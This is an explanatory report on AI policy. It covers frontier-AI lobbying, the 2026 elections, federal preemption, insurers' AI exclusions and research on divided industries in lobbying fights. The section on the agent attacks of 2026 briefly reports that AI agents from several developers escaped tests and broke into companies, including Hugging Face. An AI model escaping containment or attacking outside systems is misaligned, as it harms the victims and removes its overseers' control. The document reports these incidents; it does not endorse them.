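Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. The table combines figures from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | Total |
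|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million | More than $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.6 million | $6.5 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6 million | $13.1 million |

These totals cover everything each company lobbied about, so they are a poor measure of lobbying on AI safety laws. Meta's included children's online safety and energy, and Anthropic's included its dispute with the Pentagon.

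Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed for elections. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into its own election effort but later took back $25 million.

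If Leading the Future's backers kept their commitments, they and Meta put in about seven times as much as Anthropic. The spending did not produce a Congress friendlier to the industry. In November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's gift could hardly have caused a national swing of that size, and the national result does not show whether either side's money helped in individual races.

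The elections also undercut an argument for an early deal. In late 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht advised safety advocates to accept preemption in return for federal rules on frontier models, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes. Leicht expected the industry's election spending and growing public concern about other AI issues to weaken the advocates' position. A year later the advocates had a third state law, in Illinois, and a more sympathetic Congress. Hashim had argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that every new state law would improve their bargaining position in Washington, and so far he has been right.

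### Floor preemption after the November elections

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would leave stronger state laws in place. It would also expand mandatory incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

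This change could determine whether Massachusetts can adopt its Senate's plan for evaluations every 120 days. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties of that kind, even if the federal evaluations were less frequent. Under floor preemption, Massachusetts could keep its schedule if the schedule counted as more protective than the federal requirement. That could be hard to decide, since a state might require more frequent evaluations but give evaluators less access. Courts would probably have to settle such disputes.

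Trahan's version could fail even with a Democratic majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. They would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and his administration has been trying for a year to override state AI laws.

Floor preemption could also reduce industry support for the bill somewhat. OpenAI and CCIA have wanted a federal law largely because it would replace differing state rules, and a floor would let those differences continue. Anthropic has less reason to object because it has said states should keep an important role, but its revised draft will be better evidence of how large a role it has in mind.

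## Insurers and AI risk

Auto insurers campaigned for safer cars because they had to pay for crashes. Many insurers have instead tried to avoid paying for losses from AI, and since 2025 they have asked state insurance regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Those regulators approve policy wording but have no authority over how developers test their models.

### Excluding AI from business policies

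General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or harms a person's reputation. Most American insurers build these policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published six forms for excluding generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harm such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for harm such as defamation, and a third removes cover for injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

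Under the broadest form of AI exclusion, a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim about that job, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. By July 31, 2026, state records contained 4,078 AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It probably overstates the change, because an insurer that files one exclusion in 40 states can account for 40 records. It also does not show how many policies contain the exclusion.

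Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI-related damage, and state regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. WR Berkley proposed an exclusion for any claim linked to any use of AI. AIG also filed for exclusions but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" them, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

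Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about one large claim. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not easily absorb thousands of claims in the same week from a fault in a widely used model.

### New policies and a private safety standard

Other insurers sell cover for these excluded risks. Armilla, which works through the Lloyd's of London market, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025. It covers false outputs, declining performance and mistakes by AI agents, according to Beinsure. Armilla offers limits of $25 million or more per customer (Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*). A $25 million limit is useful to a company whose chatbot misquotes prices, but it is 2.5 percent of the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe in California's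 SB 53.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, comes closer to acting as a regulator. Fortune (2025) reported that it raised $15 million in 2025 to combine insurance with audits and certification. AIUC certifies AI agents against a standard with 50 requirements. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 AIUC insured the voice AI company ElevenLabs against data leaks and financial losses from false outputs, with backing from traditional insurers.

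A July 2026 AIUC report, written with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies that don't mention the agents (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC does have a product to sell, but the spread of exclusions suggests that many insurers share its concern.

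### After the agent attacks of 2026

That same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had escaped tests and attacked companies. These attacks concern cyber insurance, which pays the costs of hacking and system failures. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Some are discussing narrower exclusions, such as for cases where one model's failure hurts many customers at once.

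The law firm Stewarts expects a typical cyber policy to cover a victim in Hugging Face's position, because the policy applies to unauthorized access whether a person or a program is responsible. Coverage for the developer is less certain. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a developer's cyber policy may not cover an attack on someone else, and that its professional liability policy would generally require a claimant to allege a wrongful act.

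Some underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price, have begun to distinguish AI that humans supervise from AI that runs by itself. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests that they ask whether a named person is accountable for each system and what it can access. Such questions may make companies that use AI more careful, but they put little pressure on the developers that train it.

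Developers, technology trade groups and safety organizations have dominated the public debate over frontier AI bills. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Cristian Trout, a research fellow at the AI insurance firm AIUC, called SB 53 "a step in the right direction" because insurers need the information it makes developers report. He was giving his own view after the law had passed, which is a much weaker intervention than State Farm's lawsuit against the government.

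### Do insurers have the same reasons to act as they did with cars?

Auto insurers handle enough crashes to see which cars cost more to insure and whether a new device helps. AI claims are much harder to count. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that companies do not have to report many AI incidents, and that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that AI helped write the malware. Trout replies that insurers can cheaply attack an AI system themselves to find its weaknesses. IIHS similarly used crash tests to get evidence without waiting for real crashes, but insurers already knew from their claims what kinds of crash to test.

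Auto insurers also could not stop covering crashes, because they would have had nothing left to sell. Generative AI is a small part of what a general liability policy covers, so an insurer can exclude it and keep the customer.

Even where an insurer covers AI, the worst losses would mostly fall on someone else. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The largest technology companies can also insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that cover only their parent company.

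Finally, Haddon could point to a steering column that cut driver deaths and injuries, and to seat belts that already existed, but AI has no remedy with comparable evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on how to make AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

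Cyber insurers are the best candidates to do what auto insurers did. They pay the victims of attacks but cannot redesign the models that carry them out, just as auto insurers could not redesign steering columns. They would also find it hard to stop covering AI risks, because a broad AI exclusion could, according to Stewarts, destroy the commercial value of a cyber policy. A rule requiring developers to contain their agents could therefore save insurers money. But cyber insurers can pass on rising costs faster than auto insurers could in the 1970s. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The agent attacks also caused no reported damage, so cyber insurers do not yet have large losses to point to.

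### Many small losses and one enormous one

Suppose an insurer has $5 billion in capital. It could insure a million drivers, each with a 5 percent chance of a $10,000 claim every year. Or it could insure against a single AI catastrophe that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. The average yearly loss is $500 million in both cases, but the catastrophe would cost ten times the insurer's capital. The table leaves out premiums and assumes the insurer can pay claims only from its capital.

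| | A million drivers | One AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly harm | $500 million | $500 million |
| Most the insurer can pay | Every claim in a normal year | $5 billion of $50 billion |
| Insurer's average yearly loss | $500 million | $50 million |
| Insurer's yearly saving if a safety measure halves the risk | $250 million | $25 million |
| Chance of ten years without a claim, before and after the measure | Practically zero | 90 percent, then 95 percent |

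With drivers, the insurer would see the benefit within a year, as claims fell from about 50,000 to 25,000. With the catastrophe, the measure would prevent an average of $250 million of harm a year, but the insurer would save only a tenth of that because bankruptcy caps its losses. It would also struggle to tell whether the measure worked, since ten years without a catastrophe are likely either way.

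These averages understate how much an insurer would care, because its managers do not want it to fail and regulators take control of insurers that run short of capital. But the easiest way for it to avoid bankruptcy is to refuse the business or set a low limit on cover. Trout estimates that even the largest companies can buy at most about $20 billion of cover in total. In his 2026 article, he writes that insurers are already balking at covering OpenAI and Anthropic for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over much smaller harms.

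### Can insurers regulate AI developers?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. In Trout's summary, insurers have to estimate how much harm an activity causes and which precautions are worth their cost. They can then inspect customers, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover the worst ones and pay for safety research.

One difficulty with insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay. Trout accepts this but argues that insurance can still reduce harm if customers were already taking too little care. He thinks AI developers do so because they are racing for market share and their safety research also benefits competitors. A single accident could also turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, yet each would rather let the others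 pay to prevent it. An insurer that covered all the main developers would gain from research that no single developer wanted to fund.

Competition can discourage insurers from making their customers safer. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge a lower premium because it hasn't paid for the improvement. In later work on AI, Schwarcz and Wolff draw on more than two decades of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, partly because customers disliked intrusive checks. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so companies with better security got little discount. After an attack, some insurers also supplied lawyers who kept the investigation's findings out of writing, which reduced the risk of a lawsuit but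 made it harder to learn from the attack.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and commonly require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. He also points out that the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year. This shows that cyber insurers can price their customers' combined risk, but they could do that without making any one customer safer.

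As a fallback, Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on a developer's size, would slow the race by making developers pay now for harm they might cause later. The premiums look too small to do that. He estimates that insurers would charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 1.5 percent of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025. Trout says the main developers could afford the premiums, so most of the restraint on them would have to come from inspections and conditions on cover.

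His best evidence comes from nuclear power, where insurers employ engineers, inspect plants and adjust premiums to what they find. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would occur about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report estimated once in 20,000 years, but the insurers' figure was much closer to the actual rate. But AI models change faster than reactors, so an inspector's knowledge of one could be out of date within months.

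### Proposals to give insurers a stake

Governments could require developers to buy insurance. Trout warns that a broad requirement with coverage limits of about $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives. He would instead require only the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion each in coverage for named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and infrastructure failures, and would bar them from using captives.

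Insurers probably would not sell that much cover voluntarily. Trout therefore wants developers to form their own mutual and lend it engineers. If the developers refused, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Nuclear power has both kinds of insurer. A mutual would have the expertise that outside insurers lack, but it would be owned by the companies it was supposed to discipline. It might inspect its members carefully and still oppose stricter laws, as a trade association would.

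Insurance also depends on liability, since a developer that owes victims nothing has little to insure. The experts whose report shaped SB 53 suggested in a draft that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response on the Institute for Law and AI's website that gives its writers' own views, argues that insurance probably would not work without liability. The liability shield in Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have removed much of insurers' reason to care about the largest disasters.

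*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes for AI the nuclear industry's model of strict, limited and exclusive liability. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, only the developer would be liable, and the law would cap what it owed. Under ordinary negligence law, an insurer can sometimes save more by hiring a good lawyer than by preventing an accident. Strict liability removes much of that incentive. Workers' compensation had a similar effect after states made employers responsible for accidents in the 1910s. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery must account for some of the fall.

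In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects that strict liability would make people pay twice, once for their own health insurance and again through higher prices that cover companies' liability premiums. This objection is serious for everyday injuries but weaker for a disaster that would overwhelm ordinary insurance. For harms too large for any insurer, an essay in Noema suggests punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a developer risked a catastrophe but caused only a smaller accident, a court could use punitive damages to penalize it for the catastrophic risk while it could still pay.

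A testing institute modeled on IIHS would need less legislation. Insurers could pool incident reports, pay for the same tests on every major model, and publish the results by name. Business customers already want proof that AI products are safe, so poor ratings could reduce a developer's sales. AIUC's standard is a start, but the company is less independent of AI developers than IIHS was of carmakers. An Anthropic cofounder has invested in it, and its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*). AIUC also sells the certificates it issues, whereas hundreds of insurers funded IIHS, and none needed a carmaker's business.

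Such an institute would need funding from insurers, and exclusions make that less likely because an insurer that has removed AI from its policies saves nothing when models become safer. Cyber insurers have a better reason to contribute, though each would be tempted to let the others pay, as Geico and Progressive did with Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety.

The government could cover losses beyond what private insurers can pay. Utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required them to carry insurance, made clear who was liable and committed the government to covering the largest losses. Congress also had to support terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion and led many to stop covering terrorism.

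A government backstop can make private insurers willing to cover the first few billion dollars of losses, which gives them a reason to inspect developers. It can also subsidize dangerous behavior if developers pay nothing for it. Trout suggests charging developers a premium that rises with the risk, which would work like a tax on risky behavior. To set that premium, the government would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which is the same problem that keeps private insurers away.

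## What studies of many lobbying fights say about divided industries

Historians and journalists usually write about companies that broke with their industry when the rule passed, not when it failed. Suppose dissenting firms support 100 safety rules and 40 of them pass. If writers cover 20 of the successes and only 3 of the failures, dissenters will appear to win 87 percent of the time rather than 40 percent. The fights over airbags, the ozone treaty and tobacco regulation all ended in a rule. SawStop's campaign did not, but it lasted two decades, and few companies keep a losing campaign going that long.

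Studies that sample fights at random avoid this problem but have another. Companies often support a rule only once it looks likely to pass, so rules that a dissenting company supports may pass more often even if its support has no effect. In the invented example below, popular bills pass 80 percent of the time and unpopular ones 20 percent, whatever companies say about them.

| | With a dissenting firm | Of which passed | Without one | Of which passed |
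|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 popular bills | 60 | 48 | 40 | 32 |
| 100 unpopular bills | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| All 200 bills | 70 | 50 (71%) | 130 | 50 (38%) |

Bills with a dissenter's support pass nearly twice as often overall, even though the support made no difference to any of them. A large sample alone therefore does not rule out the possibility Hacker and Pierson warn about, that a business may want a law without having caused it to pass.

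### Why business often loses when it is united

Smith found in *American Business and Political Power* that American business loses legislative fights, even when it is united, unless the public is on its side. He studied lawmaking after the Second World War and used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify issues that united businesses, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability.

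Smith attributes this to media coverage, which is also heaviest on these issues. Voters learn enough from it to hold their representatives to account, so legislators follow their constituents more closely. A company can much more easily win a small exemption that nobody has heard of. The 1966 car safety act fits this pattern, since it passed unanimously after a public scandal, without significant help from insurers.

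Companies may unite because a popular bill threatens all of them, and then lose because the bill is popular, so it doesn't follow that unity itself makes business lose. The issues Smith studied are also broader than most safety rules. A rule on table saws gives toolmakers a reason to unite, but most other businesses have no stake in it and most voters never hear of it. His findings suggest that an industry is most likely to win disputes that get little public attention, so a dissenting firm might help such a rule simply by making the dispute public.

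### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

A random sample is the best protection against picking only famous cases. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed a random sample of 98 federal lobbying issues for four years. Sixty percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

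Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, counted 214 "sides" across 98 issues, or about two per issue. A side includes everyone who wants the same outcome, so a large company may share one with a small charity while another large company opposes them both. Wealthy groups often have wealthy opponents, so their money partly cancels out. This evidence suggests that businesses oppose one another fairly often and that a dissenter's budget is unlikely to decide the result.

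The study also found a strong bias towards existing policy, which works against most dissenting firms. A company that wants a new safety rule has to get it through every stage, and its industry can block it at any of them. State Farm was unusual in defending a rule the government had already adopted.

The kind of opponent a business faces seems to matter more than its budget. In *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) used the same 98 issues to compare how often business succeeded against different opponents. In a summary of their research, Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues write that business can be effective when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents cannot fight every battle. A rule may pass through several congressional committees, an agency and the courts, and a consumer group with three lawyers cannot follow it through every stage.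 A dissenting firm that can oppose its industry at each stage may therefore matter more than its budget suggests.

Other research appears to show that powerful groups do get their way. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts Baumgartner's results with a study in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page recorded where 30 leading interest groups and the 10 industries that lobbied most stood on roughly 2,000 policy questions. Those positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both findings can be true because Gilens and Page studied a small elite of organizations, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared whatever groups were active. But Hacker and Pierson's warning also applies to Gilens and Page's result, since experienced lobbyists may avoid asking for things they cannot get.

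### Companies that gain when their rivals pay more

Climate policy offers the best evidence on firms backing rules to raise their rivals' costs, because researchers can estimate in advance which companies a rule would hurt most. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, asks why some firms lobby for carbon limits that raise their own costs. She built and tested a model in which such limits shift market share to the firms that can adjust most cheaply. In the model, which includes foreign trade, a domestic rule may help a clean firm against domestic rivals but hurt it against imports. A firm with a cost advantage at home may therefore not support the rule.

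Electric utilities face little foreign competition, and many took positions on the 2009 Waxman-Markey bill that matched how it would affect their costs. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold tradable permits for what they emitted. Exelon, which generated more than 90 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, could expect a gain equal to 36 percent of its operating income. Pacific Gas & Electric, which had no coal plants, could expect a gain equal to 8 percent of its operating income. Both supported the bill. Southern Company, which faced the highest compliance costs of any utility, opposed it and had spent more than $21 million on climate lobbying in 2007 and 2008.

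The bill is also a well-documented case in which an industry split did not produce a law. Exelon, Pacific Gas & Electric and several oil companies had joined environmental groups in the US Climate Action Partnership. According to *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013), the partnership published a carefully negotiated blueprint in January 2009, and the House passed the bill that June by 219 to 212. The Senate never voted on it.

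Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a statistical analysis of the lobbying records, which estimated that lobbying by both sides reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. The estimate covers one bill, and a 13-point shift would still have left the result uncertain, so it is compatible with the weak average effect of money that Baumgartner and colleagues found.

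Opponents of climate rules also spend more than supporters. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, estimated that the average firm spends $295,921 a year on lobbying against climate policy and $164,991 on lobbying for it. Counting the companies on each side can therefore make a split look more even than it is. If ten companies support a bill and ten oppose it, the opponents may well be spending more, and they only need to stop the bill.

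### Companies that turn against their own products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to ban a pesticide. Syngenta had once held the patent and been the only seller. In *For Safety or Profit?*, Perlman (2019) uses the lawsuit to introduce the more general question of when a company will ask for stricter standards on its own products.

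Whether a company supports a ban on its own product depends heavily on patents. Suppose a patented pesticide earns its maker $50 million a year, and a newer patented product would earn $30 million if the government banned the old one. The company opposes a ban because it would lose $20 million a year. Then the old patent expires and other firms start selling cheap copies. The company now earns $5 million from the old pesticide and $12 million from the new one, which has to compete with the copies. A ban would raise its total from $17 million to $30 million, so the company now has a financial reason to point out the old pesticide's dangers, even though they haven't changed.

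Perlman developed a formal model of such choices and tested it on American pesticide standards. She studied tolerances, the limits on how much pesticide residue may remain on food, according to Lab Manager's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains*. Pesticides suited the study because there are thousands of these limits and companies' requests to change them are public. After she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, the companies' commercial interests still explained a significant part of the changes made between 1996 and 2015.

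Perlman argues that companies get the rules they want through the information they give regulators, which can happen even if no official is corrupt or sympathetic to them. The company that developed a pesticide usually knows more about its risks than anyone else, and it can decide which studies to pay for and when to draw attention to them. Even if everything the company tells regulators is true, they may hear about a risk only when the news is useful to the company, which may be years after it could have found the risk.

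A regulator should not reject such evidence, since a warning can be correct even if the company profits from it. But the regulator has good reason to ask how long the company has had the evidence and whether the replacement has gone through the same tests. Rules that make companies report safety data on a fixed schedule also give them less control over when they disclose it. DuPont does not fit this pattern, because its original CFC patents had long expired.

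### How to tell a real preference from accommodation

These studies mostly take a company's stated position as given. Broockman used the archives of business groups and politicians to test such statements in the case of Medicare. In January 1964 the National Association of Manufacturers told Congress that the government should encourage private health insurance by "abandoning the field". That November, Democrats won a landslide. Within weeks the association was discussing Medicare's passage as possibly "inevitable", and it urged its members to support a voluntary insurance plan from John Byrnes, a Republican congressman. Yet in a January 1965 poll, its members were still almost unanimously against Medicare in any form.

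This kind of evidence is easy to misread. In February 1965 an official of the association wrote privately to Byrnes that industry could strongly support his plan, and listed five advantages. Swenson took the letter as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman noticed that all five advantages were over President Johnson's bill, not over having no program. He compares the letter to one asking a dentist for a less painful root canal, which would not prove that the patient wants the operation.

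Insincere support can still change the result. Wilbur Mills, the Democrat who chaired the House committee responsible for the bill, added Byrnes's plan to Johnson's. Byrnes had meant his plan to limit Medicare, but it became the part that pays for doctors' visits. Broockman points out that opposition can be insincere too, because a company that likes a bill may hide its approval to win further concessions.

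In *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, Grumbach (2015) concluded that much of the corporate support for carbon limits before 2010 was strategic. Oil companies and coal-burning utilities wanted most of their permits free and resisted auctions, and some remained in trade groups working against the legislation. Duke Energy, which generated nearly 70 percent of its power from coal, was a prominent supporter. Its chief executive, Jim Rogers, had said in 2005 that a company facing a political parade could "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". By contrast, Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate rules.

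Asking for free permits is weaker evidence of insincerity than staying in a trade group that opposes the law, since even a company that wants the law would like to keep its own costs low. Membership is also hard to interpret, because trade groups do many things for their members. Rocchi adds in *Climate Protagonists?* that industry-wide lobbying groups make it hard to tell what any one company is doing, and that federal law requires only limited disclosure.

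Donations are a poor guide to the positions companies take on bills. In *Moderation or Strategy?*, Thieme used records from Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where lobbyists can or must declare their clients' positions on individual bills. Most corporations and trade groups took more conservative positions on bills than their donations to politicians suggested. A company may give money to a legislator who favors regulation just to get a meeting.

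The most useful evidence is often how a company behaves after the threat has gone. In 2011 the main carmakers supported a federal fuel economy target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. After Donald Trump became president, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler supported relaxing it. Ford later joined Honda, BMW and Volkswagen in a deal with California to keep stricter standards. General Motors sided with the administration until shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election, then changed sides again. Its support in 2011 was probably accommodation, since its position followed the politics so closely.

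Even this test can give the wrong answer. Hyundai and Nissan had the most efficient fleets and should have gained from a strict standard, yet they too sided with the Trump administration, possibly because they feared trade penalties. Companies' interests also change. Dominion, a utility, cut coal from 47.5 percent of its generation to 15 percent between 2006 and 2017, and in 2016 it defended the Obama administration's limits on power plant emissions in court. That support was probably sincere, but it is weak evidence of what Dominion wanted ten years earlier.

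| Evidence | Suggests a real preference | Suggests accommodation | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Support before the rule has much chance | Support soon after an election or court ruling makes the rule likely | New evidence of harm may arrive at the same time |
| Private documents | They prefer the rule to having no rule | They prefer it only to a stricter rule | Writers leave out what their readers already know |
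| Different audiences | The company says the same to everyone | It supports the rule in public and funds a group that fights it | It may belong to the group for other reasons |
| Conduct once the threat has passed | It defends the rule | It asks for repeal or weaker enforcement | Its interests may have changed, or it may face a new threat |

A real preference can still be selfish, as Exelon's probably was, but knowing it is real helps predict whether a company's support will last.

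Outsiders can see when AI developers took their positions and compare what they told different audiences, but they have few internal documents like those that tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits. Anthropic's 2025 campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws is hard to explain as accommodation, because a company that merely tolerated state rules would have welcomed the chance to escape them. Anthropic could still have been protecting its reputation. OpenAI's support for the New York and Illinois laws came late, so it looks more like accommodation. These judgments rest on a handful of bills in less than three years, and developers still face the threat of regulation. If Congress or the courts removed the state laws, it would be much easier to tell which developers had wanted them.
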